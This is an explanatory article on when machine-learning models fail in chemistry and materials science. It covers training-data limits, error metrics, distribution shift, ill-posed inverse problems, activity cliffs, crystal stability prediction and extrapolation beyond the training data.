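# When data-driven models fail in scientific work: the limits set by training data and when to avoid machine learning

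## How a data-driven model learns, and what it takes from its data

A data-driven model is a mathematical function that researchers fit to examples rather than derive from theory. Its input is a description of a molecule or crystal, and its output is a property such as solubility or energy. Researchers now build most of these models with machine learning, a family of methods that adjust the function's parameters, often millions of them, until it closely reproduces the examples. Chemists and materials scientists use these models mainly for speed. Making and measuring one new compound can take weeks, and even a routine quantum-mechanical calculation takes many hours of processor time.

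A data-driven model's predictions depend on which examples it learned from, how accurate they are, and how similar they are to the new case. *When not to use machine learning*, a 2022 perspective article in MRS Bulletin by Matthew Carbone of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, was an early direct discussion of when scientists should therefore avoid these methods. Carbone compared machine learning to a jackhammer, a fine tool that nobody should use for brain surgery. He did not intend to discourage researchers from using it where it fits.

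### One prediction, step by step

The formation energy of a crystal is its energy relative to the pure elements in it. If a cell of the crystal has energy E and contains nᵢ atoms of element i, whose pure form has energy Eᵢ per atom, the formation energy per atom is (E − Σ nᵢEᵢ) / Σ nᵢ. For table salt it is about −2.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and the minus sign means that sodium and chlorine release energy when they combine.

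The first step is to turn the crystal into numbers, called its representation. A list of the proportions of each element is enough for some purposes, but it gives diamond and graphite the same representation because both are pure carbon. Richer representations include the arrangement of the atoms. *Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction* (2026) compared representations that used 25, 122 and 1,557 numbers to describe each of the same 503 structures. People can design the representation, or the model can learn one during training. *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence* (Cheng, Ser and colleagues, 2024) describes a designed representation used in chemistry, the fingerprint, which is a string of bits that mark which substructures a molecule contains. A graph neural network instead starts from the atoms and the bonds between them and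 learns its own representation. Designed representations work well with little data because they already contain chemical knowledge, while learned ones typically need a great deal of data.

Labels are the known answers attached to the training examples. They are plentiful for formation energy. In *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) assembled 154,719 crystals with computed values.

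Training then means choosing the parameters θ that minimize a loss, a single number for how far the predictions lie from the labels. A common choice is the mean squared difference, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the representation of crystal i, yᵢ its label and f the model. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the small change in the parameters that lowers the loss fastest and applies it. Other models work differently. A random forest, for example, averages the answers of many decision trees. Carbone observes that the procedure, however elaborate, reduces a distance between predicted and true values. This holds for nearly all of this work, which is called supervised learning.

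A small loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will predict new data well, because a flexible enough function can memorise the examples. Researchers therefore divide the data into three parts, as Vital, Armenta-Rico and Sauceda (2025) explain in *Machine Learned Force Fields*. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to choose settings that training leaves fixed, such as the number of layers in a network. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to measure the error they report. The test error usually falls as training data is added, then levels off above zero because the model's formula is not the one that generated the data.

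Finally, someone uses the model on new crystals, which are the deployment data. The crystals in the databases are relaxed, meaning that a quantum-mechanical calculation has moved their atoms to positions of minimum energy. New candidates have not been relaxed, so a model that needs relaxed positions as input requires the calculation it was meant to avoid.

### Measuring the error

Four invented predictions, in eV per atom, are enough to show the three usual error measures at work.

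| Crystal | True value | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.00 | −2.90 | +0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | −2.00 | −2.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.25 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the errors without their signs: 0.80 / 4 = 0.20 eV per atom. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error: √(0.28 / 4) ≈ 0.26 eV per atom. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because squaring gives extra weight to large errors, such as the one for crystal D.

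R², the coefficient of determination, compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values around their mean. That mean is −1.50 and the squared deviations from it add up to 5.00, so R² = 1 − 0.28 / 5.00 ≈ 0.94. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts −1.50 scores 0. The score depends heavily on the spread. If the four true values were evenly spaced between −0.15 and +0.15 and the errors were unchanged, MAE and RMSE would stay the same, but R² would drop to −4.6.

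Negative R² values do occur in practice. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, tested whether models could identify stable crystals. Stability depends on a crystal's energy above the hull, which is how far its energy lies above that of the most stable mixture of competing phases. A value of zero means the crystal is stable. A crystal at −1.00 eV per atom is unstable if its competitors reach −1.05, but an error of 0.10 can easily make it look stable. One neural network, CGCNN, had an R² of −0.60 and a larger MAE than the constant answer (0.138 against 0.124 eV per atom). Yet 44% of the crystals it classified as stable were stable, against 15% for random guesses. It performed tolerably on crystals far from the threshold and badly near it, where most of them lie. Riebesell and colleagues concluded that the measure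 used to evaluate a model should fit the decision a scientist has to make.

### Where the labels come from

Experimental labels describe the real material, but they are scarce. *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy* (2026) had only 1,384 structures with measured formation energies. Because the dataset was so small, the study repeated its split into training and test data 30 times, in case a few unusual materials skewed the result. The Materials Project's *Leaderboard* for property prediction shows the gap between computed and experimental data. Its task on computed formation energies has 132,752 crystals, and its task on steels has 312.

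Most labels for crystals come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method. Following all the electrons of a solid at once is intractable, so DFT works with their overall density and approximates the part of the energy that this simplification leaves unknown. *The Roadmap of Inorganic Computational Materials Databases* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formation energy takes tens of processor-core hours to calculate and typically agrees with experiment to within 0.05 to 0.1 eV per atom. DFT is less accurate for other properties. Its common versions underestimate band gaps, the energy an electron needs to start conducting, by 30–50%, and more computing time does not fix this. A model fitted to DFT labels learns to predict what DFT would give, including its bias.

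Text-mining, in which software extracts facts from published papers, supplies data that neither calculation nor a single laboratory can provide in bulk. The Materials Project hosts synthesis recipes from the literature, and *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) reports that text-mining has also found compositions missing from the main experimental catalogue of crystal structures. Language models now do some of the extraction, and *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this use. A text-mined dataset can contain only what the papers report.

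### What the databases hold

The Materials Project, a free database launched in 2011, comes up most often in this field. Horton and colleagues counted 178,627 materials in it, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) gives more than 200,000 as of late 2025. The June 2026 release added 74,052 from GNoME, a machine-learning search for new crystals, according to the *Introduction* to the database's documentation. Other databases are larger. Liu and colleagues put the Open Quantum Materials Database at over one million compounds and AFLOW at over three million. Alexandria is based on more than five million DFT calculations, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025).

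How a dataset was computed matters as well as its size. The Materials Project's *Calculation Details* specifies that every calculation is for zero temperature and zero pressure, with the cell and atoms relaxed twice. The project's use of DFT also requires a perfectly ordered repeating unit. Many real compounds are disordered, with different elements sharing the same sites more or less at random, so the project must construct an ordered stand-in for them. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that more than one stand-in is possible and that the chosen one can miss details such as how far two solids dissolve in each other.

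A model may not learn effects that are missing from its training data. Carbone gives the example of optical properties in the Materials Project. They vary because compositions and structures vary, and hardly at all because heat displaces atoms, since the calculations don't include heat. A model trained on these data may capture the effect of swapping one element for another but handle the distortions in a warm crystal poorly. Whole properties can be missing too, as nine of the nineteen families of computable properties that Liu and colleagues surveyed have essentially no systematic database.

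### Data, prior assumptions and the test set

Carbone argues that a data-driven model is reliable only within "the union of the data and prior information" used to build it. Prior information, or a prior assumption, is knowledge that people build into the model before training, such as a symmetry, a length scale, or the form of an equation. For example, rotating a crystal does not change its energy, and a model with that fact built in does not have to learn it from thousands of rotated copies. Carbone uses a sine curve to show how powerful such assumptions can be, and separately discusses inverse problems in which one input has several possible answers.

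He called the thesis tautological himself, and it is, because a fitted model can't contain anything that neither the data nor the assumptions put in. It is hard to tell what the data and assumptions together cover for a particular model, because a crystal that looks new to a chemist may be ordinary in the model's representation, and one that looks ordinary to the chemist may be new to the model. Finding out takes experiments, and their results are only as reliable as the test sets used.

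Carbone argued that a test set has to be new to the model and should also resemble the deployment data. Setting aside a random tenth of a database meets the first requirement but can fail the second. As a quick check, he suggested mixing the training and deployment data, drawing samples blindly, and seeing whether you can tell which set each came from. If you can, the two sets differ statistically, which is called a distribution shift, and the model will probably fail. He conceded that passing the check guarantees nothing, since changes that people can't see can also make a model fail. In science, the shift usually comes from training on simulations and deploying on measurements. That works for some tasks, such as identifying a crystal's symmetry from scattering data, and much less well for others. Carbone would not use a model where nobody can check it on deployment data.

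A random split can also put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The Materials Project contains many, including polymorphs, which are different crystal structures of one compound, and *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) warns that splitting them this way inflates scores. A grouped split avoids this by keeping each family of cases on one side. Grouping by formula keeps polymorphs together. Grouping by chemical system, the set of elements present, is stricter, as in *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?* (2026), where no test compound had the same set of elements as any training compound. Random splits can inflate scores in reaction prediction too. A model in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (2025) ranked the right product first 65% of the time on a random split, but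 its accuracy was lower when all reactions from one document or one author had to stay together.

A stricter test is not necessarily more realistic. Riebesell and colleagues objected that when around 100,000 diverse examples are available, artificial groupings can test situations that no user will meet. They preferred to generate test data the way a real search would. Their benchmark, Matbench Discovery, trains models on the Materials Project and tests them on a separate collection made by substituting elements into known crystal structures. The models receive only the unrelaxed structure as input. About 33,000 of the 215,000 distinct test crystals are stable.

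### What the models do well now

Models have improved greatly on that benchmark. They are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals it finds. On the live table of the Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery*, M3GNet, from September 2022, scores 0.569 and the best model of October 2026 scores 0.935. The mean absolute error fell from 0.075 to 0.017 eV per atom, so the best models now reproduce DFT considerably more closely than DFT reproduces experiment.

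Better designs account for part of this, and more data for another part. The table lists two versions of one network, EquiformerV3+DeNS, with the same size and date. The version trained on 146,000 materials from the Materials Project scores 0.863, and the one trained on 6.6 million materials from several databases scores 0.931.

The leading entries are universal interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy and forces for arrangements of atoms across much of the periodic table. In 2022, Carbone cited interatomic potentials as a success because people fitted each one to a single system and did not expect it to work on another. People now apply one potential to many systems. *ILMlip* (2026) reports melting points for seven metals and salts from one universal potential, with a mean absolute error of 58 K. Liu and colleagues describe FastTrack, which uses universal potentials to estimate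 how easily ions move through a solid, a key property for batteries. It is about a hundred times faster than DFT, and its estimates are within a few hundredths of an eV of DFT results.

Models can also correct some of DFT's errors. *RECAST* (2026) learned the difference between calculated and measured crystal structures from 18,056 pairs, and was tested on chemical systems that were entirely absent from its training data. The corrected structures were closer to the measured ones than those from DFT alone or from DFT with a constant adjustment.

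## Questions that a fitted function cannot answer

An ordinary fitted model returns one answer for each input, and training pulls that answer towards the labels of similar inputs. This does not suit some scientific questions. A measurement may fit several structures, or the description of a material may leave out what causes the effect. A tiny change to a molecule may greatly alter its behaviour, and two candidates may differ in energy by less than the model's error. More examples of the same kind cannot resolve an ambiguous measurement or fill in an incomplete description. They help with sharp changes mainly when they lie close to the change, and they have helped a great deal with small energy differences.

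### One measurement, several structures

A given crystal produces one diffraction pattern. An inverse problem asks for the source of a given signal, and different sources can produce the same signal. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that changes abruptly when the data change slightly.

Carbone's example is phase retrieval. In coherent diffraction imaging, X-rays scatter from a small object onto a detector. Each scattered wave has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its crests). A computer could reconstruct the object directly from both, but the detector records only intensity, the square of the amplitude, so the phases are lost.

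Three points in a row are enough to show what goes missing. Suppose they scatter with strengths 1, 5 and 6. The intensity pattern depends only on the products of strengths, summed for each separation:

- each point with itself: 1² + 5² + 6² = 62
- neighbours: 1×5 + 5×6 = 35
- the two ends: 1×6 = 6

A row with strengths 3, 7 and 2 also gives 62, 35 and 6. The two objects scatter with the same intensity at every angle, although neither is the mirror image of the other, so nobody can tell from the pattern which one was in the beam. If we know from other evidence that the strongest scatterer must sit at an end, only the row 1, 5, 6 and its mirror image remain. Carbone recommends narrowing an inverse problem in this way until each signal has a single source. He argues that machine learning can excel within that narrower set.

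A model that skips this step will still give an answer. Suppose that two equally common structures, with bond lengths of 2.0 and 3.0 ångströms (Å), produce the same spectrum. A model that predicts *a* for that spectrum has an average squared error of ½(*a* − 2.0)² + ½(*a* − 3.0)², which reaches its minimum of 0.25 Å² at *a* = 2.5. A least-squares model therefore predicts about 2.5 Å, which is wrong for both structures, and more training spectra would only bring the prediction closer to 2.5 Å. In general, the lowest mean squared error that any such model can reach is the average of Var(*y* | *x*), the variance of the true answers among cases that share an input.

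Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. Under mean absolute error, every prediction from 2.0 to 3.0 Å has an average error of 0.5 Å, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the shorter bond made up 70% of the training examples, minimizing squared error would give 2.3 Å and minimizing absolute error would give 2.0 Å for the same spectrum.

Carbone concluded that machine learning "can only model functions", by which he meant cases where each input has a unique output. This is true of the model in the example and of the type of model his article mainly covers, but not of machine learning in general. A generative model learns a probability distribution over possible answers and draws samples from it. A well-trained one would return 2.0 Å in about half its samples and 3.0 Å in the rest. One could still call this a function that maps a spectrum and a random number to a structure,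 but then Carbone's claim would no longer rule out inverse problems. Putting error bars on a single answer works less well. Carbone warns that they may be too wide to be useful, and here they would give 2.5 ± 0.5 Å, centred on a bond length that never occurs.

Even a perfect generative model cannot determine which structure is in the sample when both explain the spectrum equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the spectrum equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the spectrum's probability under each structure. Here that ratio is 1, so the spectrum does not change the odds. If the people who built the training set had included nine short-bonded structures for every long-bonded one, the model would return the short bond 90% of the time, whatever was in the sample. Identifying the structure requires a second kind of measurement or independent knowledge of the material.

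Ambiguity does less harm in design, where more than one answer can be acceptable. A chemist who wants a crystal with a certain band gap can use any crystal that has it. LeMaterial's *LeMat-GenBench* benchmark scores crystals proposed by generative models on measures such as formation energy and stability.

### A cause missing from the input

Scientists can create the same ambiguity by leaving relevant information out of the input. A model that receives only composition must predict the same hardness for diamond and graphite, because both are pure carbon. Adding the arrangement of the atoms to the input would help, but adding more samples of carbon would not. Reaction records that omit the temperature have the same defect.

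How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring atomic structure depends on the property. For formation energy, the loss is surprisingly small. In *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) tested five published composition-only models on 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project. These models give every structure with the same formula the same energy, so the team kept only the lowest-energy structure for each formula. Most of the models came about as close to DFT as DFT comes to experiment. The best, a neural network called Roost, had a mean absolute error of about 0.06 eV per atom. CGCNN, a network that also receives the positions of the atoms, roughly halved Roost's error, to 0.034 eV per atom.

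Structure is the better input, but as Bartel and colleagues acknowledged, it is usually unknown for a compound that nobody has made. A search for new compounds therefore has to use guessed structures or rely on the formula alone.

### Small changes with large effects

Models generalise best when a small change in the input makes a small change in the answer. Medicinal chemists rely on a similar assumption, that similar molecules bind to a protein about equally well. An activity cliff is an exception, a pair of similar molecules that bind with very different strengths, sometimes because they differ by a single atom. Chemists express binding strength as an inhibition constant, Kᵢ, a concentration that is lower when the molecule binds more strongly. One measure of a cliff's steepness divides the difference in log₁₀ Kᵢ by one minus the similarity. A pair with similarity 0.95 and a hundredfold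 difference in Kᵢ scores 2 / 0.05 = 40, while a pair with similarity 0.5 and a tenfold difference scores 1 / 0.5 = 2.

Each molecule has one true Kᵢ for a given protein, so an activity cliff is not ambiguous in the way a spectrum can be. A flexible function can represent the sudden jump in Kᵢ, but the model has to learn where the jump is, and a training example on the wrong side of it is misleading.

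The standard test is MoleculeACE, which has 30 datasets, each covering one protein target. Two molecules form a cliff if they score above 0.9 on at least one of three similarity measures and their Kᵢ values differ at least tenfold. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on MoleculeACE, including its own new graph network. The table lists the average root-mean-square error, in log₁₀ units, for six of these methods.

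| Method | Input | All molecules | Cliff molecules | Other molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCliff | Molecular graph | 0.665 | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Support vector machine | Fingerprint | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.629 |
| Chemprop | Molecular graph | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.694 |
| LSTM | Molecule as text | 0.742 | 0.871 | 0.678 |
| Simple neural network | Fingerprint | 0.763 | 0.833 | 0.728 |
| GCN | Molecular graph | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.892 |

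The support vector machine, a method much older than any of the graph networks here, has the lowest error on cliff molecules. Its error of 0.751 means a typical prediction of Kᵢ is off by a factor of about 5.6, against 4.3 for other molecules. Cliffs raise this method's error by about a fifth, but the choice of method matters more. GCN, an early graph network, does worse on ordinary molecules than the support vector machine does on cliffs. The benchmark scores each molecule separately, so it does not directly measure whether a model predicts the gap between the two partners.

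Kim and colleagues blame the weakness of ordinary graph networks on over-smoothing. Each layer mixes an atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after several layers the atoms look alike and a one-atom difference between two molecules has almost vanished. In a fingerprint, the same difference flips particular bits. For one protein target, the team measured the rank correlation between cliff partners' gap in binding and their distance apart in each representation. It was only 0.04 for GCN, 0.11 for fingerprints and 0.21 for GraphCliff. ChemBERTa, a language model trained on molecules written as text, did no better in *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026), where its cliff pairs were spread as randomly as other pairs on every target.

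Changing the training has had mixed results. In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) added training penalties that push molecules with different activities apart in the network's internal representation. The molecules did separate, but they saw no clear gain in predicting the activities, and the best error on cliffs was 0.762.

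*When Molecular Similarity Works* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a simpler change, giving errors near cliffs more weight during training. The team tested this on lipophilicity, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water. Without the change, five networks had errors 1.4 to 1.8 times as large on the molecules most exposed to cliffs as on the least exposed. For one network, Uni-Mol, the reweighting reduced that ratio from 1.78 to 1.25 and also lowered the overall error. The team's larger experiment, on a dataset of small molecules called QM9, is weak evidence about cliffs because its "similar" pairs had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

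A richer input may help more. In *qcGEM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a representation on quantum-chemical calculations of how electrons are distributed in a molecule. It had the lowest average error of the 33 representations tested on MoleculeACE, both for cliff molecules and for all molecules. However, the team fed every representation to the same kind of simple neural network, and Kim and colleagues found that fingerprints did much worse with such a network than with a support vector machine. The result therefore does not show that qcGEM beats the best older method.

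Models may be more useful for finding activity cliffs than for predicting which structural change to make there. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, analysed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small replacement. His model ranked the most cliff-prone position on a molecule first 53% of the time, against 27% by chance. When it predicted which replacement to make there, the rank correlation with the true effects was only 0.27, and it fell to −0.31 for molecules with unfamiliar cores. Cuccarese concluded that the question of which replacement to make is not tractable from the molecule's structure alone.

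### Differences smaller than the error

Whether a crystal is stable depends on small differences in energy. A plot of formation energy against the proportion of B shows these differences for compounds of two elements, A and B. A string stretched beneath all the points, from pure A to pure B, traces the lower edge of the convex hull. Compounds on this edge are stable, and any other compound's height above it is its energy above the hull.

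Suppose the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom and A₃B has one of −0.20. Pure A is at zero by definition. A₃B is one-quarter B, halfway in composition between pure A and AB, so the hull there is at −0.25 and A₃B is 0.05 eV per atom above it. A₃B releases energy when it forms from the elements, but it can release more by separating into AB and pure A. It would be stable if its formation energy were −0.30 eV per atom.

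Bartel and colleagues used a related quantity, the decomposition energy. For an unstable compound, it equals the energy above the hull. For a stable compound, it is negative and gives how far the compound's energy lies below that of competing phases. Across their 85,014 compounds, formation energies averaged −1.42 eV per atom, with a typical spread of 0.95. Decomposition energies averaged 0.06 with a spread of 0.12, and the two quantities were essentially uncorrelated. An error that is small relative to the formation energy can therefore be as large as the decomposition energy, which determines whether the compound is stable.

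Take two phases with the same composition whose true energies differ by 0.03 eV per atom. A model predicts both, and each prediction has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ = 0.08. The error in the difference has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ = 0 and the result is 0.113. The model then puts the phases in the wrong order about 40% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation drops to 0.036 and the order is wrong about 20% of the time. With independent errors, a model that is wrong only 5% of the time would need σ to be about 0.013.

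DFT tends to make similar errors on similar compounds, and these largely cancel when one energy is subtracted from the other. Bartel and colleagues put its error relative to experiment at 0.1 to 0.2 eV per atom for formation energies, but as low as about 0.04 eV per atom for many decomposition reactions. A model with the same average error as DFT is therefore less useful for comparing compounds if its errors are more random.

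### Stability predictions in 2020

Bartel and colleagues built a hull from each model's predicted formation energies and compared it with the DFT hull. Calling every compound unstable would have been right 60% of the time. Four of the five published composition models did little better, at 65% or less. Roost, the fifth, reached 76%, and CGCNN reached 80%.

In a harder test that resembled a real search, the team removed from the training data all 267 compounds of lithium, manganese, oxygen and one other transition metal, a family of interest for battery electrodes. Nine of them were stable. No composition model found more than three of the nine, and the one that found three also wrongly labelled 24 others as stable. CGCNN found five and wrongly labelled six others as stable, but it had a large advantage because its input was the correct structure, already relaxed by DFT.

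Training the composition models directly on decomposition energies made their predictions worse, and none of them found any of the nine. Bartel and colleagues explain that a compound's stability depends on the energies of all the competing compounds as well as its own. The input does not describe those competitors, and the discovery of a new one can change whether the compound is stable.

The team also measured how far the models' errors cancelled. They added random errors, drawn from each model's own error distribution, to the true energies and rebuilt the hulls. With random errors, Roost's error in decomposition energy would have been 80% higher, so its actual errors cancelled considerably. CGCNN's would have been only 26% higher. CGCNN did better on the battery compounds mainly because its errors were small to begin with.

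### Stability predictions since then

Riebesell and colleagues designed Matbench Discovery, which uses unrelaxed structures as inputs, partly in response to these results. They plotted each model's average error against the distance of crystals from the hull and marked a "triangle of peril", the region where the error is larger than the distance. Universal interatomic potentials had the narrowest triangle. These models are trained on the forces on atoms as well as on energies, so they can relax a guessed structure before predicting its energy. Every model was more likely to misclassify an unstable crystal as stable than the reverse. The team suspected that this was because stable materials are unusually common in the training data.

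The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because Bartel and colleagues built their hulls from predictions. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the benchmark always uses the DFT hull, so a model's systematic errors cannot cancel against errors in the competing phases. Using the DFT hull suits a model that selects candidates for DFT calculations, while using predicted hulls suits a model meant to replace DFT altogether.

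In Riebesell and colleagues' current table, the top-ranked model is right about 93% of the time when it classifies a crystal as stable, up from 44% for M3GNet in 2022. The top model's mean absolute error of 0.017 eV per atom would correspond to a σ of about 0.021 if its errors were normally distributed. It would then put the two phases in the example in the wrong order about 16% of the time, even with independent errors. Real errors are less regular than a normal distribution implies. One leading model from 2025, eSEN-30M-OAM, has a mean absolute error of 0.018 but a root-mean-square error of 0.067, so most of its predictions are very close and a few are far off.

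More training data cut the error from 0.029 to 0.018 eV per atom between the two versions of EquiformerV3+DeNS. But "stable" still means stable relative to the competing materials in the database. Of the roughly 33,000 test crystals that count as stable, only about 20,000 remain stable when also compared with one another.

Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested universal potentials on about 1.45 million structures, mostly alloys, from the AFLOW database that none of the models had trained on. They counted a structure as stable if it lay within 0.025 eV per atom of the hull. On structures that AFLOW shares with the Alexandria database, the best potential scored an F1 of 0.936 against AFLOW's classification, while Alexandria's own DFT energies scored 0.913. The potential therefore disagreed with AFLOW no more than a second set of DFT calculations did,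 though this does not make it more accurate than DFT.

Choosing the most stable structure for a given composition remains harder. From a median of 25 candidates, the best potential picked AFLOW's lowest-energy structure 59% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. On the compositions that AFLOW and Alexandria share, with about ten candidates each, the potential succeeded 92% of the time and Alexandria 91%.

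## Why predictions fail where training data are thin or absent

A model can be badly wrong about a case unlike any in its training data, even when the question has one answer and the input contains everything that matters. Fitting constrains the model's function only at the training points. Everywhere else, the prediction depends on which functions the model can represent and which of those the training favours.

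### A sine wave with a gap

Carbone illustrates the problem with the function sin(4x), a wave that repeats every π/2 (about 1.57). He gave two models a few points on the wave, with none between x = −1 and x = 1. A small neural network fitted the points well but was wrong in the gap and beyond both ends of the data. The other model, a Gaussian process, followed the wave much better across the gap.

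The network failed in the gap because its loss measures errors only at the training points. The curve between −1 and 1 can take any shape without changing the loss, so training does not favor the correct one. Carbone describes the resulting errors as essentially random. A similar test in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models* (2023) found a more regular pattern. A network with three hidden layers of 35 neurons predicted a nearly straight line through the region without data. Changing the number of neurons changed the line's slope but never produced a wave.

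A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. The prediction at a new point x* is

k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where y holds the training values, K the kernel between every pair of training points, k* the kernel between x* and each training point, and σ² the variance of the noise. This is a weighted sum of the training values. With a single noise-free training point, and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, it reduces to k(x*, x₁)y₁.

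Suppose that point is at x = 1.5, where the wave has the value −0.28, and we want the value one period to the left, at x = −0.07, in the middle of the gap. A common kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), makes the correlation between values fade with distance over a length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 0.3, the correlation between the two points is about one millionth, so the model predicts 0. A periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²) with period p = π/2, gives them a correlation of exactly 1, so the model predicts −0.28, which is correct.

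The kernel succeeds because a person looked at the points, guessed that the function repeats, and built that guess into it. The data are then needed only to fit details such as the period and the height. If the guess had been wrong, the kernel would have copied the wrong values into the gap. Carbone also reports that his Gaussian process returns to zero, its prior mean, far from the data. A strictly periodic kernel would repeat forever, so his kernel presumably also let correlations fade with distance.

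### What different models do beyond the data

Different types of model behave differently outside the range of their training data. Suppose we train several types on noise-free examples of y = x² for x from 0 to 1, then use them to predict y for larger values of x.

| Model | Answer at x = 2 (truth 4) | Answer at x = 10 (truth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 1 | about 1 |
| Network of rectified linear units | about 3 | about 19 |
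| Gaussian process with a fading kernel | depends on the length scale | about 0 |
| Fitted formula a + bx + cx² | 4 | 100 |

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average training label in each. Every input above x = 1 falls into the last region, where the labels are close to 1. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so it cannot predict a value above the highest training label either. Boosting adds the outputs instead, so the total can exceed that label when an input combines several favourable features that never occurred together in training. *Extrapolative ML Models for Copolymers* (2024), which predicted polymer properties from the sequence of units in the chain, found random forests unreliable for extrapolation, while boosted trees and deep networks improved as the training set grew. In that study, training data that covered a wider range of properties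 helped more than a larger amount from a narrow range.

The limit on extrapolation matters less when a case that looks new to a chemist has input values within the range of the training data. In *Accelerated discovery of multi-elemental reverse water-gas shift catalysts using extrapolative machine learning*, tree models found good catalysts containing elements absent from the training data. The input described each element by its properties, and the new elements' properties lay between those of familiar elements.

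A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is therefore made of flat pieces, and beyond the last join it continues straight. In the table, the slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so the network reaches about 1 + 2 = 3 at x = 2. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved how quickly the output approaches a straight line for an idealised two-layer network with infinitely many units and infinitesimal training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the gap between the network's slope and a constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Ordinary networks behaved the same way in experiments. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the data always had an R² above 0.99, and the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

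The same team found that such a network converges to the true function everywhere if that function is linear and the training data extend in every direction. This no longer held when one input was constant in the training data. If a chemist runs every training reaction at 25 °C, for example, no fit can recover the effect of temperature from those data.

Networks can also learn curved functions if the right curve is built into their design. Xu and colleagues found that units which square their input extrapolate a quadratic well in a two-layer network, but not in a four-layer one, which produces higher powers. They also tested graph networks on shortest paths. The shortest distance to a node is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the last step. If the design already takes the minimum, the trainable part only has to learn addition, which is linear,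 and the network can handle graphs much larger than any in its training set.

### How many examples it takes to cover a space

Data become thin very quickly as the number of inputs grows. Sampling one input at ten evenly spaced values requires ten examples, but sampling every combination of ten values for each of 20 inputs requires 10²⁰.

Statisticians have a more exact version. Suppose that all we know about a function of d inputs is that it has s bounded derivatives. Then the average squared error that a method can guarantee from n noisy examples falls at best as

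n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

Halving the error therefore requires 2^((2s + d)/(2s)) times as many examples. With s = 1, that factor is 2² = 4 for two inputs and 2¹¹ = 2,048 for twenty. These factors apply to predictions within the region the data come from, so the need for more examples comes from thin coverage, not extrapolation.

Smoother functions need less data. A function of twenty inputs with ten bounded derivatives needs only four times the data to halve the error, the same as the rough function of two inputs. The formula also describes the worst case among all functions of a given smoothness. Many real properties depend mainly on a few combinations of their inputs, which is one reason models with hundreds of inputs can work with thousands of examples.

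### Whether models only interpolate

A common summary is that machine-learning models interpolate but do not extrapolate. *Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials*, a review of solar-cell materials, still describes predictions as more stable inside the space of the training data and less reliable outside it. Carbone wrote that flexible models are exceptional within and close to the convex hull of the training data, but often fail spectacularly beyond it.

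The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. With one input variable, the convex hull of the training data is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a string pulled tight around the points.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that when a model has many inputs, almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A point can be in the hull only if each of its coordinates lies within the range seen in training. For one input and N training examples, a new value from the same distribution falls within that range with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). With 100 examples and 200 independent inputs, the probability that all 200 values fall within their ranges is (99/101)²⁰⁰, or about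 2%. The probability of being in the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the box those ranges define. The paper also cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls outside the hull approaches 1 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

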